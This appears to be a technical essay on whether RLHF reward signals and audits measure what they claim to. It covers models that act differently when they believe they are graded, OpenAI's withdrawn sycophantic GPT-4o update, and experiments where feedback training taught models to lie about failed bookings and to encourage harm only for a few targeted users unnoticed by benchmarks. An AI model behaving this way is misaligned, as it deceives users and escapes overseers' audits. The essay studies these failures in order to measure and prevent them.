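If a policy has learned to pad its answers only because padded answers scored well, new samples will contain the padding, and raters can judge how much harm it does. If the policy instead chooses its answers to suit the grader, they depend on what it believes the grader rewards, so validity evidence collected under one belief may not hold under another. Such a policy may also write kinds of answer that training never rewarded. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail in this adversarial case.

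Even fresh samples may then misrepresent how the model behaves in use. Suppose it answers well at rate $g$ when it treats a prompt as graded and at rate $u$ when it doesn't. If it treats a share $a$ of audit prompts and a share $b$ of ordinary prompts as graded, then

$$\text{audit result} - \text{result in use} = (a-b)(g-u)$$

With $g$ at 95%, $u$ at 75%, $a$ at 80% and $b$ at 10%, 91% of the answers in the audit are good, compared with 77% of the answers users get. The difference disappears if the developer samples the audit's answers from ordinary use, because $a$ then equals $b$.

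There is good evidence that models can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies 79% of the time, up from 68% for its predecessor. There is less evidence that $g$ and $u$ differ much. Anthropic says this awareness did not affect Opus 4.8's behaviour, and the effects it found in the later model were mostly stylistic.

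Blind selection can also produce a gap between audit and use if a habit depends on features that only training prompts have. When Anthropic rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the stylistic habits became less common but awareness of the grader fell only modestly, so something besides that awareness was contributing to the habits.

### Whether this is just understanding the task

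Much of this reasoning may be ordinary comprehension. A student who wonders what an examiner wants is usually trying to understand the question. Nostalgebraist argues that any capable model will infer where its input came from and why someone wrote it, and that "outside the story" has no clear meaning. On this view, the rise to 20.6% partly reflects better comprehension, since those prompts were tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves write that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm". On one of their tests, metagaming increased while the rate of misconduct ended about where it started. Schoen replied to nostalgebraist that the models reason about monitoring and rewards that appear nowhere in the task, though he agrees that the concepts need better definitions.

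The sceptical reading works less well for the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's. Following a grader's preferences about code may be sensible when nothing depends on the choice, but a model that gives an even number to a user who asked for an odd one has not misunderstood the request. The model represents what the user wants and produces something else for the grader, so "faking" is more than an analogy here.

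Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but thinks they do so mainly when a task looks graded. He writes that the same models hardly ever try to cheat in his daily work. Schoen disagrees and says they cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding. If nostalgebraist is right, $g$ is lower than $u$ for such tasks, and an audit made up of coding tests would make the model look worse than it is in use.

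## The GPT-4o update that flattered users

If auditors sample answers from ordinary use, the model can't behave differently for the audit, but the auditors still have to record the right thing about each answer. In April 2025 OpenAI tried a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users. They liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic.

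OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

### What changed in training

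The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives in every conversation. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained the episode on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The longer account followed on 2 May.

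OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models against several reward signals. In choosing these signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

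A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal takes away 1 point for each unit of flattery, while user ratings add 3. If user ratings get 20% of the weight, each unit of flattery changes the total reward by

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 3 = -0.2$$

and training still discourages it. Now suppose that memory lets the model flatter people about things they care about, so that user ratings add 5 points per unit. The change becomes +0.2, and training encourages flattery. Memory without the new signal would have left the change at −1. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gave no weights, but they show how two changes can each pass a test and then fail together.

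Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the user ratings contributed to the flattery, because the company published no experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI also wanted the update to improve the model's default personality, and that alone may have caused some of the flattery. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute used examples of warm answers, and no user ratings, to train five models to sound warmer while preserving factual accuracy. The warmer models were 60% more likely to give a wrong answer, according to The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*, and they more often agreed with users' false beliefs.

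### The release as a validity argument

To justify the release, OpenAI needed to conclude that the new version would serve ChatGPT's users better than the old one. It had four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Inference it supported | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | The model performed well on the test questions | Whether it agreed with users too readily |
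| Safety evaluations | It met OpenAI's standard on misuse and on questions about suicide or health | Whether it harmed ordinary users by agreeing with them |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Those users liked it | Whether it did them any good |
| Expert testers' impressions | Its tone and style had changed | What was wrong, and how often it happened |

No evidence supported the inference that responses users approved of also benefited them. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release checks measured sycophancy. The testers didn't name it either, though some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

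In Kane's terms, the testers had raised a possible rebuttal, though a vague one. OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because users in the A/B test had liked it. That result could not resolve the testers' concern, because people may like a model for being more helpful or for being more flattering. If a helpful update and a flattering one would each win an A/B test 80% of the time, a win gives no information about which of them the company has made. Testing a million users would have measured their approval more precisely without showing the reason for it.

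User ratings had a similar weakness when used as a reward. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a good reason to read the conversations that received one, but a much weaker reason to train a model to avoid thumbs-downs, because the model can do so either by correcting its mistakes or by agreeing with users who are mistaken. The ratings also may not represent all users, because people choose whether to click, and those who enjoy praise might click more often.

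### A flawed measure or a bad use of a sound one

There is a case for putting this episode on either side of Messick's line between flawed measurements and accurate ones that do harm.

If the ratings were meant to measure benefit to the user, they were flawed in both of the ways he described. They rose with flattery, which is irrelevant to benefit, and they missed effects that appear only after the conversation. A study in *Science* with 2,405 participants found that people can approve of answers that make them behave worse. Some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that a single exchange with a sycophantic model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or settle the conflict, yet they preferred such models. Making the delivery more neutral without changing the content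 made no difference, according to WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026). OpenAI's testers, who were worried about tone and style, may therefore have noticed the less harmful part of the change.

People can also give similar ratings to models that behave very differently. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% if told to agree at almost any cost. About 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss policy questions or get advice on emails they had written. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings did not differ significantly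 between the version with no special instructions and the one that nearly always gave in. But these people weren't asking factual questions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, so the differences not reflected in the ratings may have mattered little for those tasks.

One argument is that OpenAI used the ratings badly, since nobody has shown that they mismeasured approval. The A/B test indicated that users liked the new version, and apparently they did. On this view, OpenAI had a sound measure of immediate approval but gave it too much influence in training and wrongly let it outweigh the testers' doubts. OpenAI's own account leans this way. The company says that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly and that the launch was the wrong call.

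The training problem is better explained as a measurement error. A more accurate measure of benefit would have penalised flattery, although a more accurate measure of approval would have rewarded it just as much. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI can't reasonably say it set out to measure approval alone. The launch decision is better explained as an error of interpretation, because OpenAI had a correct result about approval and drew a conclusion about something else from it.

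The promised changes address both the measurement and how its results are used. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, which should repair the measurement. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add an optional trial phase for interested users and announce updates more fully. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

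Two of the remedies in the first statement are less convincing. One was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would catch flattery that people tire of, but a user whom ChatGPT has told for a year that he is right about his family may still be very satisfied with it. The other was more personalisation. Researchers at MIT and Penn State University later found that such features often make models more agreeable over long conversations, according to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. Letting users choose a blunter personality may help them, but a model that remembers a user's opinions can agree with more of them.

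### Training on simulated users' ratings

An experiment published months before the update had isolated the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO, an algorithm designed for such ratings, then made the approved answers more probable and the others less probable. Each round therefore used new feedback on the current model's own answers.

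In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error hidden from them. They tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel given the weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

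Real people seeking therapy would often reward honest advice, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what the prompt revealed about their character. It encouraged them and gave proper advice to nearly everyone else. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users.

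Standard tests didn't reveal the harm either. This model scored about the same as before training on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, probably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training, the benchmark scores improved, but the harm hardly fell, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each round often helped more. In the booking setting, though, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model talked users out of booking instead. Lamparth and colleagues found similar substitutions when correcting reward models.

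The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward them. It does show that fresh feedback from the trained model's own conversations can cause the harm when the feedback records only approval. OpenAI's case was easier to detect than the 2% experiment because the flattery was widespread enough to become obvious within three days. If the model had flattered only a small group of users, the A/B test would have looked just as good and the rollback might have come much later.

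### Sycophancy after the rollback

Rolling back the April update did not remove sycophancy. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary from the time, points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while before the update. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) later compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. A language model played users with conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscientific ideas in 20-turn conversations, and two people graded every reply. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, reinforced delusions and bad advice together. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. When the researchers retested one of the models two months later through the API, which software developers use, its behaviour had reversed, although its name was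 the same.

Most researchers measure sycophancy only through the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compares the API with the chat websites that the public uses. Klem and Peters submitted 1,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 1,000 conflicts told once from each side. An answer counted as sycophantic if it validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing. For the paired conflicts, the model counted as sycophantic if it cleared both sides of blame. The table pools all four measures.

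| Model | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

A developer or researcher who tested only the API would have underestimated how much sycophancy users of the first three models encounter. The cause is unclear, though companies often give their chat products extra instructions to be warm and supportive. Some of the sycophancy measured may also be ordinary politeness, because gentle criticism counts as sycophancy here. Telling both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault is harder to excuse. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% on its website, while ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher on its website than through the API.

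*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published studies on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In the newer models, abandoning a correct answer when a user objects has largely disappeared, but the tendency to match praise to the user's preferences is stronger than in the original study. That tendency may have lasted because developers can check factual answers against an answer key but have no such key for how much praise a user's poem deserves.

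## Fresh labels after every round of training

Developers without an answer key can collect fresh human labels on the current policy's answers whenever the policy changes. This is called re-annotation, and some developers do it after every round of training. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, fresh feedback did harm because it recorded only approval. Even when raters judge well, their labels apply to answers from a policy that the next round of training will change.

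### Checking a reward model and retraining it

A developer can use new labels to check the current reward model. If it agreed with raters on 75% of pairs from the starting policy but agrees on only 62% of pairs from the trained one, its scores have become less accurate, and the developer can stop training or return to an earlier version of the policy. A developer can also train a new reward model on the labels and train the policy against it. The same labels can be used for both purposes only if the check comes first, because a reward model usually agrees better with labels it was trained on than with new ones.

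Retraining always leaves a lag between the answers raters have judged and the answers the reward model has to score. Suppose raters judge answers from the starting policy, $\pi_0$, and the developer fits a reward model, $r_1$, to their choices. Training against $r_1$ turns $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. Raters then judge answers from $\pi_1$, the developer fits $r_2$, and training against $r_2$ produces $\pi_2$. The evidence for $r_2$ comes from $\pi_1$ and earlier policies, but its scores have to be right for the answers the policy gives as it changes from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. Shorter rounds reduce the lag because the policy has less time to change.

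The developer can also avoid the lag by ending training. Suppose raters prefer the final policy's answers to the previous version's in 58% of 1,000 comparisons, with a margin of error of three percentage points. If the developer doesn't train the policy further, that result still applies to it, at least for similar prompts and raters. The result is good evidence for releasing this policy but much weaker evidence that the reward model is a good training target, because another 500 steps of training against the same reward model might make the answers worse.

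### What developers do

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an early version of this cycle at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained the best policy they could, asked crowdworkers to compare its answers, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. Then they trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they collected comparisons of answers from several saved versions at once.

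One experiment tested whether fresh answers helped by training two policies with identical settings against different reward models. The first reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The second learned from about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons involving best-of-n answers, and 15,000 involving answers from policies already trained with human feedback. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. Because both reward models learned from about the same number of comparisons, the improvement came from which answers people had labelled. However, the crowdworkers' ratings of the repeatedly updated policies didn't match what the reward models predicted.

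Bai and colleagues also devised a check that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a policy against one of them, and scored its answers with both. The two scores agreed closely at first. Later in training, the second reward model gave lower scores than the first, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first.

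This check misses any error that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1 across answers, and that each reward model's errors have a shared part with a variance of 0.5 and a separate part with a variance of 0.5. If selection raises the first model's score by 2 points, the second model's score rises by 1.5 and quality by only 1. The gap between the two scores is then 0.5 points, half of the first score's actual inflation. In practice the shared part may be large, because both halves of the data contain answers from the same policies and labels that reflect the same raters' habits.

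Later rounds of labelling also give less information per label. In Bai and colleagues' work, the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the early models, 70% of those from best-of-n and 67% of those from the trained policies, even though it had learned from all three sources. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report the same difficulty in *Llama 2*. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and as the models improved, annotators called far more pairs nearly equal.

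Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose the better of two answers 73% of the time when the answers differ by 1 point, but 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2 points. To be equally confident about which answer is better, you need more than 20 times as many labels at the smaller gap.

Fresh labels help only if raters are asked a useful question. For part of their data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful of two. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data included few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some policies from early in the project recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have corrected this, and the researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer instead.

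### How far agreement falls between batches

More recent figures from Meta show the lag directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team regularly collected new comparisons and retrained its reward models on everything gathered so far. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators on the newest batch it had trained on and on the next batch. In the static task, annotators judged finished conversations, and in the interactive task, they chatted with the character.

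| Reward model trained on labels up to | Static, same batch | Static, next batch | Interactive, same batch | Interactive, next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | – | 66.9% | – |

On the next batch of interactive chats, a reward model agreed with annotators little more often than chance. Retraining restored its agreement, but it fell again on the following batch. The retrained models did not get worse on old batches. The December model agreed with annotators on 74.2% of September's static pairs, slightly more than the September model had.

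Changes in the policy are only one possible cause of these drops. The prompts and some of the annotators' questions also changed between batches, and some answers came from other models or from instructions to rewrite a reply. The gap may also look larger than it is, because a reward model has an advantage on a batch it has trained on. Still, a developer who judged the October model by its 72% would have been far too confident about November.

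A reward model trained on users' conversations preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but another trained on internal testers' conversations preferred it only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with users, the measure of how many people engaged hardly changed, and the measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted version 12 to the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit.

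That limit is based on one clear failure, so it is a rule of thumb for this product. Success here is also measured by engagement, which, like the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o, may rise without benefiting users.

Some developers collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses an existing public reward model to score the policy's current answers. The training is on-policy in its answers, but its human labels are as old as the reward model. Every five steps, the developers also tracked the reward score on prompts from a separate benchmark. This tests whether the higher scores carry over to new prompts, but not whether they still agree with human judgment, because no person judges the new answers.

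### What more rounds should achieve

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of repeated labelling. As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a single round of training raises the gold score to $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. Now suppose the developer covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each. Gao and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then raises the gold score by

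$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

and adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The gain over a single round is therefore $\beta d\log k$.

This gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to errors on unfamiliar answers. Those errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers people have labelled, and each new reward model starts with a smaller distance between the two. The $\alpha$ term stays the same in every round. If the proxy score rises by 1.5 per unit of $d$ and $\alpha$ is 1, a third of the rise comes from selecting on noise. Each new reward model has new random errors, but on these assumptions they are as large as the old ones, so the next round selects on noise just as much.

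The gold score $R_k$ peaks at $d = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, one round peaks at a distance of 10.3 with a gold score of 3.1, and four rounds peak at a distance of 41 with a score of 12.4. If the developer stops at 10.3 with four rounds, the score is 7.4, more than twice the score from one round.

The formula can't hold for every $k$, since quality would then grow without limit as rounds were added. Once a round covers a distance of less than 1, $\log(d/k)$ is negative and the overoptimization term adds to quality. With rounds of length 1 as the limit, a developer going to a distance of 10.3 could use about ten rounds and reach a gold score of about 10. Gao and colleagues warned that there must be some maximum number of rounds, and they left both of their assumptions for others to test. The formula also doesn't give the number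 of labels each round needs. The data limit that Aouad and colleagues proved can't provide that number, because it assumes that nobody has selected the labelled answers for quality.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and training. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million, while a 7-billion-parameter gold model served as the rater. In each round, the gold model labelled the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers varied how they combined the labels from different rounds and the reward models, and which policy each round started from.

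Repeated labelling helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and ended below the starting policy's. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences with every method of combining the labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, however, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method. Comparing average scores understated this overoptimization, because at high KL divergences the proxy and gold scores had differently shaped distributions even where their averages were close.

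Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest 1,000 or a mixed sample of constant size from all rounds. The mixed sample was only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so pooling seems to have helped mainly by supplying more data. Averaging the scores of successive reward models was no better than using the newest one when the models were small. When they were larger, averaging came close to pooling, which was still the best method.

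The choice of starting policy mattered most for avoiding severe overoptimization. When every round restarted from the original policy, results improved steadily. When each round continued from the last trained policy, the policy overoptimized early and never recovered, even though its reward models kept receiving new labels. Its answers had become so alike that further training had little variation to learn from. Starting each round from a blend of the last trained policy and the policy it was trained from improved results on average, but also failed in the runs with the worst overoptimization.

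These results fit Gao and colleagues' formula poorly. The formula describes rounds that each continue from the last, and that design performed worst in this experiment. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting from the beginning each round with a better reward model, so the distances did not accumulate. Their models were very small, and each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, with no attempt to stop at the peak. A developer who stopped each round earlier might do better by continuing from the previous round. The experiment still shows that a better reward model may be unable to repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged.

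### Answers that fresh labels miss

Labels on the current policy can miss the very answers that the next round will make common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound that shows why. Let $h$ be true quality, $r$ the corrected score, and $\rho$ the distribution from which the developer drew the labelled answers. $J$ is a policy's average true quality minus the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$. The policies $\pi_h$ and $\pi_r$ are the best ones for $h$ and $r$ with that penalty. Then

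$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \le \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\text{Var}_\rho(h - r)$$

The left side is what the developer loses by training on the corrected score. The variance measures the score's remaining errors on the kind of answers people labelled. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can make any answer more common than it was in the labelled sample, whether training follows the corrected score, true quality or a mixture of the two. If an answer makes up 0.1% of the labelled sample and 20% of the trained policy's output, $C$ is at least 200, so even small errors on the labelled answers may allow a large loss.

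The researchers tested this on medical notes. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a language model scored them for completeness. The scorer overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. The team labelled eight notes, had another model rewrite the scorer's instructions based on them, and trained the note-writing model on the new scores. Before training, only 1.6% of that model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a sample of eight had about a 12% chance of including even one such note. After training, 19.8% of its notes contained three or more.

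Their remedy is to train a trial policy against the uncorrected scorer, then label a sample of its answers that favours the less probable ones. The ideal sample, which they call the envelope, gives each answer a share proportional to the highest probability it could have under any reward function reasonably close to the scorer. They use these labels to correct the scorer, then go back and train the original policy against the corrected scorer. When they labelled eight notes chosen this way, only 1.0% of the final notes had three or more invented vital signs. Overall quality was 0.658 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.563 for the ordinary method and 0.651 before training.

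A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user believed a wrong answer and the scorer rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the right answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and 37.7% after training on the uncorrected scores. Correcting the scorer with 256 labels from the current policy left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all of those labels were for right answers. With 256 labels from the envelope, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

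Another language model stood in for the physicians in the medical experiment. The method also assumes that the scorer is roughly right to begin with, which a developer usually can't verify, and it can't find errors that the trial training never reaches. But the results suggest that developers should use some of their labels on answers from a policy that has already exploited the scorer, before they train the policy they intend to keep.

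### Reweighting the old labels

Labelling is slow and expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to update a reward model without any new labels. They used importance weighting, a standard statistical method for making a sample from one population stand for another. If a survey has half as many young people as it should, each young person's answer counts twice. For a pair of answers $y_A$ and $y_B$ to prompt $x$, the weight is

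$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_A|x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_B|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_A|x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_B|x)}$$

If training has made both answers in a labeled pair three times as probable, the developer gives that pair nine times as much weight when refitting the reward model. With unlimited data, the refitted model would be as accurate on the new policy's answers as one trained on new labels.

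With limited data, a few comparisons with large weights can dominate. Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 comparisons have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 900. The average weight is about 1, as it should be, but the effective sample size, usually calculated as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is only about 12. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of answer that are missing from the data, such as summaries ending in "pls halp".

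The method nevertheless produced better policies. With a gold model as judge, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, 71.4% after one reweighting and 73.6% after two. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO went from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three to four points.

Reweighting itself may explain little of this improvement. To limit large weights, the researchers raised every weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty so that each stage measured distance from the previous policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the method with one reweighting won 68.6%. The new penalty alone accounted for about eight of the nine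 percentage points gained. Using a weaker penalty throughout did not produce the same benefit. Importance weighting is sound in principle, but this result is weak evidence that it can replace fresh labels once a policy has moved far.

### When repeated retraining settles

Developers could stop worrying about the lag if retraining on the newest answers eventually produced the same reward model again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this happens for predictions in general. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

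Let $\theta$ be a model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using that model, and $\ell$ its prediction error. Repeated retraining means choosing

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

so each model is the best one for the data that its predecessor produced. In RLHF, $\theta$ would be the reward model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the labelled answers of a policy trained against it. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data it produces itself.

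Whether retraining settles on a stable model depends on how much the data shift when the model changes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, and let $\kappa$ be a number that depends on the shape of the error function. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon\kappa$ is less than 1, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\kappa$. If $\varepsilon\kappa$ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

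The proof needs an error function that curves upward everywhere, which neural networks don't have, so it guarantees nothing about real reward models. It still suggests that lighter training helps. In the earlier example with normally distributed features, changing a feature's weight in the score by one unit moves that feature's average by $1/\beta$. Doubling the KL penalty $\beta$ would then halve $\varepsilon$.

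Perdomo and colleagues also give a simple case in which retraining never settles. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. If it predicts at least ½, the outcome is 0, and if it predicts less, the outcome is 1. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1, and every one is as wrong as it can be. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that outcomes often jump like this in practice, since people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Answer length could cycle in a similar way. Raters mark down padded answers, the new reward model favours short ones, the policy becomes too brief, and raters reward length again.

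Pooling old and new data stabilizes the predictions in this example. If the model predicts the average of all outcomes so far, its predictions approach ½, which is the best it can do. This may be another reason pooling worked well for Wolf and colleagues, though they did not test this explanation.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version of their example, the stable model predicts the coin's bias exactly, but another model has a lower average error because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more predictable. They prove that the two models are close together when predictions change the data only a little. The 2023 review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* adds that a stable model can exist even if no available model predicts perfectly.

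For reward models the gap can be wider, because accurate prediction is only a means to better answers. Suppose a policy can write summaries in three styles, with quality 1, 2 and 3, but almost never uses the best one. Raters compare the first two, and the reward model learns to score the second higher. Training then makes nearly every summary follow the second style. New labels mostly compare summaries in that style, so they give the reward model almost no new information about the third. The cycle has settled and the scores predict raters' choices well, but the policy still almost never writes its best summaries. The bank has a similar problem if its high rates cause the defaults it predicted, because the data then confirm a forecast that made borrowers worse off.

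Repeated labeling and training can also settle on mistakes that the raters consistently make. A lack of change between rounds is therefore evidence that the lag has closed, but not that the scores measure quality.

### What a sound schedule would need

The developer should keep some labels out of training. A convenient way is to score each new batch with the old reward model before retraining on it, as in the figures from Meta. The fall in agreement measures how much accuracy the reward model lost in the last round, which is the best available guide to how much it will lose in the next. A batch used to choose between reward models no longer counts as held out, so evaluating the final policy requires a separate batch that is used for nothing else.

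These labels should also be cleaner than those used for training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. With training, one type of reward model's agreement with a randomly chosen annotator per pair rose only from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its agreement with them rose from 66.8% to about 71%. A check with single labels would have missed most of this improvement, and it could miss a decline of the same size. However, unanimous pairs are easier than average, so a developer should report results for both unanimous pairs and all pairs.

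The timing of new labels should depend on how far the policy has moved since raters last judged it. Weekly labelling, as at Meta in 2023, is easy to organise, but a policy can move much further in one week than in another. A developer could measure how quickly the reward model's agreement with raters falls in early rounds and use that to limit the KL divergence from the last labelled policy. For instance, if agreement fell from 75% to 70% within 10 nats and the developer would accept nothing lower, training would pause for new labels every 10 nats. This limit, like any KL limit, would hold only for the training method used. Training should also pause when scores exceed any in the labelled data, because Bai and colleagues found their reward models trustworthy only within the range they had checked.

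The developer should draw new prompts from ordinary use for each batch of labels, so that the checks are hard to predict. If every batch uses the same prompts, the reward model can become accurate on those prompts and stay wrong elsewhere, as schools can prepare pupils for audit items that never change. New prompts from ordinary use also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Some of the labels should go to answers from a trial policy trained further than the developer intends to go, because the next round's errors are likely to appear there first.

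## When the human raters are misled too

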